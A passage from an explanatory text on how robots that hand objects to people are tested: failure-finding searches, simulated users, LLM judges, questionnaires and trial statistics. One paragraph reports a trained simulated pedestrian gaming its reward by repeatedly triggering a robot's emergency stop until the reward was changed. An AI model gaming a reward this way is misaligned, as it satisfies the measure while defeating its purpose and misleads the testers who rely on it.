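Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, instead used a quality-diversity search, which collects many different bad cases. In their simulated task, a user steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles on a table. The robot guesses which bottle the user wants and helps move the arm towards it.

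The search varied nine numbers. Four set the positions of the two bottles within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres. The other five each moved a point on the user's path sideways by up to 5 centimetres. If all five were zero, the user headed straight for the right bottle. The score was the time the robot took to reach that bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds, and longer times counted as better.

The algorithm kept its results in an archive, a grid of 2,500 cells. One axis was the distance between the bottles, in 25 steps, and the other was how far the user strayed from the straight path, in 100 steps. The search went as follows:

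1. Generate 100 scenarios at random.
2. Simulate each scenario, record its score and work out which cell it belongs in.
3. Store the scenario if its cell is empty or if it has a longer time than the one already there.
4. Pick a stored scenario at random, change its nine numbers slightly and return to step 2.

After 10,000 simulations, which took about 20 minutes on a 64-core computer, the search had filled 63.0% of the cells on average. Random sampling had filled 48.4%, and a standard optimiser that looks for a single worst case had filled 38.9%. The gap widened when the team replaced the second axis with an estimate of how rationally the user was acting: the search filled 62.8%, random sampling 22.3% and the optimiser 24.8%. A filled cell may hold a scenario in which the robot reached the right bottle quickly, so it isn't necessarily a failure.

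Random sampling did badly for much the same reason as in the BERT2 tests. A user is nearly perfect only when all five sideways shifts are close to zero, which almost never happens by chance, so random sampling produces few competent users. Yet a robot's failures with competent users are probably the ones its maker most needs to know about.

In the most interesting failure, such a user headed almost straight for the far bottle while the other stood just in front of it, and the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis read the code and found that the robot became overconfident about any bottle it came close to. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently near each point on the path, so the robot's motion cancelled out the user's. Removing one term from the robot's cost function fixed the problem. An outsider could have found the same failure with the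 same search, but would have had to guess at the cause.

This method needs thousands of simulations, which is a problem if each one takes minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which a person sticks labels on packages while a robot arm stamps them. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome of a scenario, ran the search on the predictions and simulated only the scenarios the search selected. They then retrained the network on the results and repeated the process.

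On the joystick task, the newer method found failures with nearly perfect users and bottles that were far apart, where the older algorithm had found none. The archive is therefore not a reliable map of safe and unsafe conditions, since an area without failures may be safe or the search may not have been good enough to find them.

### How many of the failures happened with real people

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of their failures on a real arm with a real joystick, but don't say how many. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four failures on a real arm by having a user copy the simulated person's movements. In one, the robot was slow to work out which package the person was reaching for, moved towards the same one and then had to go all the way back to another. In a second, it guessed correctly but came close to its joint limits and had to stop and plan a new path.

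The four cases show that the failures can happen outside the simulator if someone moves in a way that triggers them. They don't show how often people would move that way unprompted, because neither study counted failures while people used the robot freely. Bhatt and colleagues explain that such a study would need a very large number of participants because the failures are rare, and would have to protect participants from the robot's unexpected movements.

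Checking on hardware is still worthwhile because a search can turn up failures caused by errors in the simulator. Some of the failures that Bhatt and colleagues first found came from bugs in their own software. For instance, small errors in the file that describes the robot's body prevented the simulated arm from reaching some places that the real arm could.

### Simulated workers and pedestrians

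International safety standards require hazard analyses of industrial robots to consider workers' mistakes as well as the normal procedure. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) searched for dangerous mistakes in a simple job. The worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for a driverless cart to pass, walks back, puts the part down in front of a robot arm and waits again.

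These six steps use four different actions, so there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences of the same length. Most are impossible, since a worker can't put down a part before picking it up, and removing them left 266. The search first tried the sequences that were the fewest basic errors away from the normal one. A basic error was adding a step, leaving one out, replacing one or swapping two adjacent steps. For the riskiest sequences, the search then varied the worker's walking speed and where they put the part, to see if it could make a collision worse.

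The team deliberately built safety flaws into the system so that there would be something to find. With 500 simulations, the search found an average of 34 hazardous behaviours, compared with 26.7 for random sampling. With 300 simulations, the two found about the same number (16.9 and 17.2), but the search's hazards were closer to normal work, with an average of 2.6 errors instead of 3.0. These gains are modest, but the comparison leaves out the benefit of removing impossible sequences, because random sampling also drew from the 266 possible ones. The team didn't try every behaviour, so nobody knows what share of the hazards either method missed.

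Testers can also train the simulated person to cause accidents. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, did this with a pedestrian and a delivery robot in a simulated factory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Here the actions were changes in the pedestrian's speed and direction, and the reward depended on how close the pedestrian came to the moving robot, with a large bonus for a collision.

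The best version of the trained pedestrian caused more collisions than a randomly moving one in 24 of 27 comparisons, but the collisions weren't much more varied. The team sorted them into nine types, according to features such as direction and speed. The trained pedestrian produced more types than the random one in four of the nine test set-ups, the same number in four and fewer in one. A test can therefore produce many collisions that are mostly alike, a problem that quality-diversity search tries to avoid.

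An earlier version of the reward added up the risk over time. The pedestrian would step in front of the robot to trigger its emergency stop, step away so that it started again, and repeat this until time ran out, which earned plenty of reward without a collision. Rewarding only the riskiest moment of each run solved the problem.

### Would anyone behave like that?

A search may find a failure that occurs only if a person behaves as nobody would. An engineer could reasonably refuse to redesign a robot because it hit a simulated pedestrian that was trained to get hit, with 20,000 attempts in each training run.

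A single violation is enough to show that a robot breaks a prohibition, however strangely the person behaved, as long as the prohibition covers that behaviour. "The gripper never closes near a hand" applies no matter why the hand is there. Designers who want exceptions can write them into the requirement. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues did this by excluding collisions in which the pedestrian walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

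Some of the failures also need very little strange behaviour from the person. In the two-bottle case, the user moves almost perfectly, and the position of the bottles causes the failure. The robot that reached its joint limits had correctly guessed what the person was doing. The objection is stronger against failures that need several mistakes in a row, so it makes sense to try sequences close to normal work first.

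Even the two-bottle failure depends partly on an unrealistic simulated user. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that pushing the joystick as hard as possible would free the robot, so they expect real users would always get their bottle eventually, after a struggle. The simulated user never pushed harder, so an annoying fault became a complete failure in the simulation.

They suggest a more direct test, in which experimenters put the objects where the search put them and watch whether participants do what the simulated person did. This seems practical for the two bottles, since most people who want the far one will probably head straight for it. It would be much less practical for a failure that depends on an unusual movement.

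The opposite mistake, making the simulated person too simple, may be more serious because real hazards will never appear in the simulation. The simulated worker in the factory study couldn't stray from the usual walking path, so the search could not find accidents that start when a worker takes a shortcut.

My own formatting of these results would be to treat each one as a lead.

 A search picks out failures on purpose, so the number it finds is no guide to how often they will happen in ordinary use.

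### Language models as simulated people

The simulated people described so far follow scripts, formulas or a trained policy, and none can hold a conversation. A language model can play the person in a test of a talking robot. The tester describes a character and a goal, such as a seven-year-old who wants to find matches, and the model writes the character's next remark after each of the robot's replies. In a handover, the model could write the person's next action, such as "hold the cup but don't pull", and a physics simulator could turn the words into movement.

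Natural conversation would be weak evidence that such a person is realistic. The tester would need to compare simulated and real people on the behaviour that affects the result. If simulated receivers always pull firmly, for example, the tests will leave out people like those in Khanna and colleagues' study who waited for the timer, however believable the simulated remarks are. None of the search studies above made this comparison, so the problem isn't specific to language models.

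A risk specific to simulated people is that they may share the robot's blind spots if both run on the same model or on closely related ones. For example, a simulated child might phrase every request in a way that the robot handles well, while a real child would not.

### From simulated to real people

Testers can use simulated people to find promising cases and real people to check them. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a system that controls several drones at once. It uses a form of fuzzing, which means feeding a system many varied and often invalid inputs to see what breaks. Here the inputs are the actions of the pilot, who mostly supervises but can take control.

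One of their scenarios came from a real incident. A drone crossed the boundary of its permitted area, and the pilot had accidentally left the throttle slightly too high. The drone climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400.

HIFuzz has three levels:

- **Level 1** simulates both the drone and the pilot. The team's settings allowed about 160,000 combinations of flight mode, throttle position, wind and pilot action, of which they ran 700. They sorted the results into nine groups and selected 29 tests, favouring abnormal results and borderline cases.
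- **Level 2** keeps the simulated drone but uses a real pilot with a real radio controller. Two researchers repeated the 29 tests, following prompts from a phone app. The team judged 19 of the results to be problematic.
- **Level 3** uses real drones outdoors, after a safety review. The team reported one such test, which confirmed that they had fixed a problem found at the earlier levels.

The figure of 19 out of 29 isn't a failure rate, because the team chose the tests partly for their abnormal results. But the level 2 tests did uncover faults the team hadn't expected. In one case, the drone's autopilot ignored the pilot's commands, and the two competed for control.

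Real pilots also helped explain the throttle problem. The procedure required them to move the throttle to its middle position during take-off. Field tests showed that they nearly always remembered to do this but often left it slightly off-centre, because watching several drones take off together put them under stress. A simulated pilot can put the throttle in the wrong place, but can't reveal that stress is the reason. The team concluded that a reminder wouldn't be enough and redesigned the take-off so that pilots no longer had to move the throttle.

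Testing on real hardware also matters. For several months, the team's drones had a bug that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

The level 2 pilots were members of the research team who followed instructions from an app on what to do and when, so their hands and reactions were real but they didn't make their own decisions. Chambers and colleagues plan to let people interact with the simulation more freely. Free interaction is probably the most valuable part of testing a handover robot with real people, because its users are untrained members of the public. Khanna and colleagues' participants, for example, asked the robot aloud to let go, which no script would have included.

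### Checking the tests with deliberate faults

A tester who has chosen a set of simulated or real people still needs to know whether the tests would catch a fault. Mutation testing measures this. Engineers make many copies of the system, called mutants, each with a small deliberate change, and run the tests on every one. The tests "kill" a mutant if it behaves differently from the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

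Suppose we delete BERT2's release code. None of the 200 random tests in the first study reached that code, so the mutant would behave exactly like the original and survive them. Any of the three model-based runs that ended in a release would kill it. Now suppose we instead change the program so that it crashes if the start signal comes very late. The model-based tests would miss this mutant because their simulated person always starts the robot promptly, but the random tests might kill it.

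Mutation testing is harder for learned systems, which have no lines of code to delete and may behave differently from one run to the next. In *UAMTERS*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made mutants of neural networks that robots use to recognise objects and people. Each mutant randomly switches off some of its neurons while running, either individually or in blocks. Switching off more neurons makes the mutant less reliable.

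The engineers first discard any test that the original network fails. They then run the original and the mutant many times on the remaining images, looking for objects that the mutant misses and for "ghosts", which only the mutant detects. The basic score counts a mutant as killed only if the difference is statistically significant. Lu and colleagues also devised scores that account for the network's uncertainty. In trials with seven networks and eight sets of tests, these scores distinguished better sets of tests from worse ones more effectively than the traditional score did.

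Those tests used images, so they don't show how well the method would work for whole interactions with people. A mutation score depends on the choice of mutants. Tests that catch every network with missing neurons may still miss a gripper that lets go too early. Killing a mutant only means detecting a difference between its behavior and the original's, and that difference may be harmless.

An output-only evaluator can't make mutants, because that requires changing the system. The manufacturer could make them and send the evaluator a mixture of normal and altered robots without saying which is which. If the evaluator passed a robot altered to ignore whether anyone is holding the cup, the tests would need improving before anyone relied on them.

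## Deciding whether the robot behaved well

Varied tests are of little use unless the evaluator can tell a good handover from a bad one. A test oracle is the rule, instrument or judge used to decide whether an observed behaviour passes or fails. A force gauge with an agreed limit is an oracle, and so is a panel of people who watch a video and vote.

### Why force is easier to judge than politeness

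To judge a contact force, an evaluator needs a sensor and a limit. People may argue about the limit, but once they agree on it, any two evaluators with the same recording will reach the same verdict.

No sensor measures politeness. A robot handing someone a mug may be polite if it says "here you are", or if it silently turns the handle toward them. Chur and colleagues note that a robot can often solve a problem correctly in several ways, so a tester can't simply compare its behavior with a single expected result.

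Comfort is even harder to judge, because it is a state of the person and not something the robot does. The evaluator sees only outward signs, such as a smile or a hand pulling back, and a considerate person may hide signs of discomfort. Support can take a long time to judge. For example, it may not be clear for months whether a companion robot has helped a lonely person.

For physical tasks, software can write some of the oracles. *MANGO* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that does this for simulated robots. Each oracle has a description, parameters and a logical expression, which for a handover might be "the mug is in the person's hand and the gripper is open". A second agent checks for mistakes, such as an expression that misuses a simulator function. The method works only for what the simulator can record, which doesn't include whether a real person felt rushed.

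An oracle can wrongly pass bad behaviour or wrongly fail good behaviour. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a set of 33 real defects in robot software, recommends checking for both errors. It grades AI models' repairs by compiling each one and running the robot. The repair rate was 66.7% for defects where the check was whether the program kept running, but 22.2% where the check concerned the robot's behaviour. The second group may contain harder defects, but the first check is also easier to pass, because a program can keep running while the robot does the wrong thing.

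### What each instrument records

Automatic monitors record distances, forces and times. On a real robot, an evaluator could get these measurements from cameras and a force sensor inside the object. Monitors apply the same criteria to every trial, however many there are, but they miss anything nobody thought to measure. For example, a robot that handed over a full mug upside down would pass all of BERT2's monitors.

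Observers can instead watch recordings and mark each time a listed behaviour occurs, a method called video coding. *Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes a study in which a robot bumped into a table and then reacted to its mistake. The researchers marked whether participants laughed at the reaction, described the robot as relatable, described any discomfort, or called the robot something other than "it". In a handover, observers might mark each time the person leans back, pulls twice or looks at the experimenter for help. Video coding can catch reactions that a participant wouldn't report, but observers still have to interpret them, for example by judging whether a laugh is amused or nervous.

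Observers may disagree, so researchers usually have several people code the same material and calculate a kappa score. For two observers, the formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two observers each mark discomfort in 10% of clips, they would agree on 82% of clips by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

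In *CANINE* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, four judges compared human-written and AI-written descriptions of video frames. For one model, judges with a clear preference were unanimous on 83.9% of frames, yet kappa was 0.32. This is probably because their preferences nearly always favored the same source, which makes agreement by chance very common. Reporting only the 83.9% would make the judging look more reliable than it was.

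Questionnaires record what participants report about the robot or about themselves. Two of the best known are the 24-item Godspeed questionnaire (2009) and the 18-item Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS (2017). For each Godspeed item, participants choose a rating from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. For each RoSAS item, they rate how closely a word fits the robot on a scale from 1 to 9.

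| Questionnaire | Subscale | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed | Anthropomorphism | artificial – lifelike |
| Godspeed | Animacy | dead – alive |
| Godspeed | Likeability | unfriendly – friendly |
| Godspeed | Perceived intelligence | incompetent – competent |
| Godspeed | Perceived safety | anxious – relaxed |
| RoSAS | Warmth | happy |
| RoSAS | Competence | reliable |
| RoSAS | Discomfort | strange |

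Subscale names can mislead. "Perceived safety" concerns how the participant feels, and people can feel relaxed beside a dangerous machine. A subscale has construct validity if it measures the quality in its name. Both questionnaires at least give researchers a shared set of items. Many researchers write their own questionnaires instead, and Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, point to studies that report no evidence that their scales are valid or even consistent.

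### Which methods researchers use

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 papers on robots that use large language models. Most papers used several methods, so the counts add up to more than 86:

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 70 |
| Laboratory experiments | 58 |
| Technical evaluation | 52 |
| Interviews | 29 |
| Field deployments | 17 |
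| Simulations | 14 |
| Case studies | 11 |
| Wizard-of-Oz studies (a hidden person controls the robot) | 8 |

Questionnaires appear in 81% of the papers and field deployments in 20%. Part of this gap arises because the team left out purely technical work that involved no users, but that doesn't explain why laboratory experiments outnumber field deployments by more than three to one. The exact counts are slightly uncertain because the two people who sorted the papers agreed less on the methods (average kappa 0.68) than on something as visible as the shape of the robot's body (0.89).

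The review also found that 65 papers measured the user's experience of the robot, including satisfaction and likeability, while 46 measured task time and 42 measured accuracy. Safety was measured in 24, but this often meant perceived safety, as measured by the Godspeed questionnaire. A paper may therefore report good safety results without measuring force or distance.

### Language models as judges

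Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use AI models instead. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old when the study came out, on 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms moving objects. No people appeared in the scenes, and half the attempts had succeeded. The models had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and, if so, rate its quality as high, medium or low.

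GPT-4.1 was too strict and Gemini too lenient, most clearly on the task of moving one object near another. When GPT-4.1 called an attempt successful, it was right 84% of the time, but it recognised only 25% of the real successes. Gemini recognised 73% of them, but only 56% of the attempts it called successful really were. These figures imply that Gemini passed about 57% of the failed attempts, against about 5% for GPT-4.1. The stricter judge is preferable for a safety test, even though engineers would end up looking for many faults that don't exist.

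Both models were poor at judging quality. The best result was from GPT-4.1, which matched the human rating 48% of the time. The models often missed hesitation, vibration, an unstable grip or a slight collision, and they tended to judge by how the scene looked at the end. In a handover, these are among the details that the person holding the other side of the object would notice most. The models' confidence was also a poor indicator of mistakes. Gemini assigned its answers on success or failure an average probability of almost exactly 1.

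Newer models do well on more clear-cut material. In *R^3* (2026), three people and three AI models scored 100 written answers from a model that reasons about robot tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human majority on 93 answers, and the other two models on 90 and 91. Individual people agreed with it on 94.7 answers on average, but this figure is slightly inflated because each person's own scores counted toward the majority.

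*H2R-Bench* (2026) compared human and AI scores for 660 generated videos of robots handling objects. The average score from several AI judges correlated with the human scores at 0.79 to 0.88, depending on the measure, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they show no such pattern. But an AI judge that scored every video one point higher than humans did would still have a correlation of 1. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants to rank five robots, but one who has to decide whether a single robot is good enough needs to know whether the judge is too generous.

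Engineers could also train an oracle on people's verdicts about a particular kind of robot. *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing* (Chia, Kang and Timperley, 2025) proposes having a person give feedback during training. Having people label every recorded run is slow and costly, while a program that learns without labels often can't tell good behaviour from bad. Feedback during training might avoid both problems, but the proposal is a conceptual framework and has no results yet. An oracle trained this way would also reflect the preferences of the people who trained it. If everyone who labelled the handovers liked a slow robot, the oracle would probably give a fast one a lower score.

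### When the robot fills in the questionnaire

The model that runs a talking robot can also rate its own conversations. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting questionnaire items from the robot's point of view. For example, "I enjoyed talking with the robot" became "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me".

The main study used transcripts from 25 older adults who had each talked with a robot in Swedish for about seven minutes. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic read the transcripts in English translation and filled in the items, five times per conversation. Two of the models also completed the Godspeed and RoSAS questionnaires. The study reports 1,522 evaluations, but these are repeated ratings of the same 25 conversations, so they are much weaker evidence about people in general than ratings of 1,522 separate conversations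 would be.

The models' ratings of enjoyment correlated fairly well with the participants' own, at 0.46 to 0.72. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.67 for interest and 0.18 to 0.65 for satisfaction. Some of this success may not require a deep understanding of the conversation, since VADER, a simple program that scores words as positive or negative, reached 0.67 for enjoyment and 0.56 for satisfaction.

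The models failed mainly at recognizing when participants found it strange to talk to the robot. Participants had rated this strangeness, and the team reversed their scores to measure comfort. The models' comfort ratings correlated negatively with the participants' (−0.44 to −0.67), so the people the models rated as most comfortable tended to be those who had found the conversation strangest. Seven participants reported both high enjoyment and high strangeness, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. Most participants who felt this strangeness never mentioned it, and those who did sounded curious, which the models apparently treated as a good sign.

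This result is somewhat suspect. If the models couldn't detect strangeness, the correlations should have been near zero. Strongly negative correlations suggest either that the models consistently misread curiosity, as Lockwood and colleagues argue, or that someone scored the item in the wrong direction. The finding rests on that single reversed item. The team also tried 96 invented conversations. There, the strangeness item ran exactly opposite to how happy the conversation was, and the team counted this as the same failure. But a hostile conversation with a robot might well feel stranger than a happy one, so this check doesn't settle the question.

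The team's live study compared strangeness ratings directly, which avoids the problem of reversed scores. Four members of the laboratory each talked for about eight minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people and the robot both rated enjoyment at an average of 4.5 out of 5. For strangeness, the people's average was 3.5 and the robot's was 1.25. Two people who had discussed consciousness with the robot rated their conversations 5 for strangeness, while the robot rated them 1. The robot did respond when a third person said they didn't want to talk any more, lowering its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2.

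Four colleagues are enough to show that this gap can occur but far too few to show how often, and they knew more about robots and the research than most users would. A better model might pick up subtler hints in a conversation, but no judge, human or AI, can detect a feeling from a transcript that contains no trace of it.

The models' answers to the Godspeed and RoSAS items were very consistent across repetitions. Their accuracy is unknown, because the 25 participants had never filled in those questionnaires and there was nothing to compare the answers with.

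### How ratings go wrong

Researchers check these models against human ratings, which have problems of their own, including novelty. Leichtmann and colleagues point out that many participants are meeting a robot for the first time and know robots only from science fiction, so their reactions may not hold once robots become common. Repeated sessions can reveal a novelty effect, because the ratings will drift as people get used to the robot.

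Participants may also want to please the experimenter, especially one who obviously built the robot. Higher ratings when the builder asks the questions in person than when participants answer anonymously would be a sign of this. *Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?* (2023) suggests having a robot run the experiment, because it would treat every participant the same way. But people might be polite to the robot too. In an older experiment, people rated a computer more favourably if that computer asked for the rating itself. That experiment had only ten people in each group, and Leichtmann and colleagues describe a later version with a humanoid robot and 107 participants that found no significant effect. Politeness towards the robot may therefore be less of a problem than politeness towards its builder.

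Reporting only an average can hide disagreement between raters. A robot that half the participants rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same average as one that everyone rates 3, but the first robot has a serious problem with half its users. Cultural differences can produce such a split, and most studies would miss it because they recruit students or people from rich Western countries. One project ran the same experiment in Germany, the United States and Mexico, with 47, 51 and 72 participants. It could have compared how people in the three countries perceived the robot, but two of the sites lost the data.

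People may also rate a robot as competent because it is pleasant, which psychologists call a halo effect. Wang and colleagues found that robots with better dialogue consistently get higher ratings for intelligence. This isn't always a mistake, because good conversation is partly a sign of intelligence. But it is a mistake if a chatty handover robot is rated more competent than a quieter one that drops just as many cups.

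According to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, researchers at Drexel University found that a robot's errors reduced people's trust in it whether or not it used friendly gestures. Exploratory results suggested that people were less forgiving of errors when the robot used the gestures.

A tester can check for a halo by adding deliberate failures and seeing whether the competence ratings fall. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) used a similar design, in which 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm failing in different ways to put a bottle in a bin. With video, hundreds of people can rate exactly the same behaviour, which isn't possible with live handovers. But viewers don't experience the uncertainty of a live handover, such as not knowing whether the robot is about to let go.

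### Repeating the studies

If a rating reflects a real effect of the robot's behaviour, other researchers should be able to reproduce it. Few have tried, and the results are discouraging. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team that doubted its own study of 42 people and repeated it with a different robot and 140 people, with the same robot and 200 people, and online with 396 people. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive.

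Another attempt replaced the original robot with one in virtual reality and also failed, but it had only 38 participants and could easily have missed a real effect. The three-country project did reproduce a known effect on reaction times that appears when someone shares a task with a partner, in this case a robot. It may have succeeded because reaction times are easier to measure than opinions, because the three sites shared detailed plans, or both.

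These cases are too few to give a failure rate for the whole field, but they fit with the small size of the typical study. In four reviews that Leichtmann and colleagues examined, the median number of participants ranged from 21 to 37. Studies of children may be in a worse position, since *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the lack of theory and established methods as particularly pronounced there.

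Questionnaires with many subscales make false positives more likely. Suppose a team compares two identical robots using both Godspeed and RoSAS, which have eight subscales between them. If the subscales were independent and the team used the usual 5% threshold, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would be 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. Ratings on different subscales tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower, but still well above 5%. Choosing one subscale in advance avoids the problem.

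### A handover that passes every check and gets a bad rating

Suppose a woman is using a robot for the first time, and it hands her a mug of tea. Its hand moves at 200 millimetres per second, below the second BERT2 study's limit of 250, and its gripper never closes near her fingers. She looks at the mug, takes hold of it and pulls. The gripper opens 2.8 seconds later, just within the three-second deadline, and nothing spills. Afterwards she circles 2 on the five-point scale from "anxious" to "relaxed", and writes that she thought the robot wasn't going to let go.

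The robot broke none of the BERT2 requirements in this trial, which also showed that it can release an object. Her rating doesn't change that, because none of the requirements covers comfort. But she is the best available witness to her own anxiety, and the physical results don't show that she is mistaken about it.

Whether the robot has failed on comfort depends on what the evaluator required beforehand. If most users must feel relaxed, one anxious user's rating can't settle the question. If the robot must never make anyone anxious, her rating is good evidence of a violation but not proof, because she may have been anxious before the robot moved. If the evaluator set no comfort requirement, the robot hasn't failed on comfort, but the evaluator should still find out what went wrong.

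The evaluator can start with the video. If it shows her pulling twice and then glancing at the experimenter, this supports her comment about the delay. The evaluator could then shorten the delay to one second, leave everything else unchanged, and run both versions with new participants who don't know which one they are getting. If the faster version gets better ratings, the three-second deadline was too long, and engineers can replace it with a shorter one that an automatic monitor can check. If the ratings stay the same, the cause may be something else about the robot, or people may be uneasy with robots in general.

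For now, the evaluator can justify saying that the robot met its physical requirements in this trial and that one user found the handover uncomfortable, possibly because of the delay. The evaluator should report these results separately, because a buyer who saw only a combined score, such as 80%, would not know that the robot kept within its limits or that the woman thought it wouldn't let go of her tea.

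## How many trials support a claim

No number of tests can prove that a robot will never drop a mug of tea, but a long series of successes can show that a high failure rate is very unlikely. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trials there are and whether they resemble each other and ordinary use.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose a robot fails with the same probability p in every handover, and the result of one handover doesn't affect the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A robot that fails 2% of the time would get through 300 handovers without a failure only about 0.2% of the time, so an evaluator who sees 300 successes can reasonably conclude that the failure rate is below 2%. A robot that fails 0.5% of the time would do the same 22% of the time, so the evaluator can't rule that rate out.

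By convention, evaluators rule out any failure rate that would give a perfect record less than 5% of the time. After n trials without a failure, the highest rate p that they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 handovers without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/300, or 1%.

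The number of trials rises quickly as the target gets stricter. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 handovers without a failure for 95% confidence, and about 4,600 for 99%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. A computer can run that many in simulation, but 46,000 handovers to real people would be a very large project.

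"95% confidence" means that a robot with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. It doesn't mean that this robot's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that also depends on how good such robots usually are. If almost every robot of this type were bad, one that passed could easily be a bad robot that passed by luck.

The number n should include only trials in which the failure could have happened. The 200 random tests in which BERT2 never released the object provide no evidence of how safely it releases objects. The limit also depends on the test oracle. If the oracle detects only half of the drops, 300 trials without a recorded drop give a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

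A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same 1% limit from 300 to about 470. If the manufacturer then repairs the robot, the evaluator arguably has to start again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different robot.

### Ten handovers from each person

Testers rarely find 300 people who will each take one object, and are more likely to find 30 who will each take ten. But someone who pulls an object too gently to make the robot release it will probably pull too gently the next time, so ten handovers to one person provide less information than ten handovers to ten people.

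Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample several patients from each clinic. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* measures similarity within a group by the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, the share of total variation that comes from differences between groups. This correlation is 0 when belonging to the same group makes no difference and 1 when everyone in a group gives the same result.

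The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size m, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials, which is roughly the number of independent trials that would give the same amount of information.

With ten handovers per person and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 handovers are then worth about 300/3.7 = 81 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.6%. Other assumed correlations give quite different limits:

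| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 30 | 9.5% |

In the last row, the effective number of trials equals the number of people. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that measuring more than one member of a group has no advantage if all the members are identical.

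The design effect comes from the variance of averages, so it gives only an approximate limit when there are no failures. An example suggests the approximation is reasonable. Suppose the robot fails a third of the time with one person in ten, perhaps people with a weak grip, and never fails with anyone else. Its overall failure rate is 3.3%, and the correlation is about 0.31. If 30 people take ten objects each, the chance of seeing no failures is about 4.5%, mostly because the sample might not include anyone with a weak grip. If every handover instead had a 3.3% chance of failing, independent of the person, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be about 1 in 26,000.

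Recruiting more people therefore helps much more than running more handovers with the same people. With a correlation of 0.3, doubling the handovers to 20 per person raises the effective number of trials from 81 to only 90, while doubling the number of people instead raises it to 162. An unlimited number of handovers with the same 30 people would be equivalent to only 100 independent trials.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and 300 trials without a failure can't show whether it is right. The correlation is the variation between people divided by the total variation. With no failures, both are zero, so the correlation can't be calculated. The evaluator could use the figure from a similar robot that did fail, or estimate one from something that varies in successful trials, such as how hard people pull. But two handovers with similar pulls don't necessarily have similar chances of failure.

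Reporting the limit for a range of correlations is more honest. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, a survey of 536 people in 12 class sections, used a range because its data no longer showed which section each person was in. The effective sample size fell from 373 at a correlation of 0.01 to 100 at a correlation of 0.10. The evaluator of a handover robot could report that the failure rate is probably below a limit of between 1% and 5%, depending on how much people differ.

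### Failures that come in runs

Consecutive trials can also be related even if a different person takes part each time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons. A system may receive a series of similar inputs that all cause it to fail. One failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely. Or conditions around it may steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Independence is more plausible if demands on the system are rare and both the system and its surroundings return to the same state between demands.

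To show how much this matters, Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers. The first, x, is the overall probability of failure. The second, λ, is the probability that a failure follows another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

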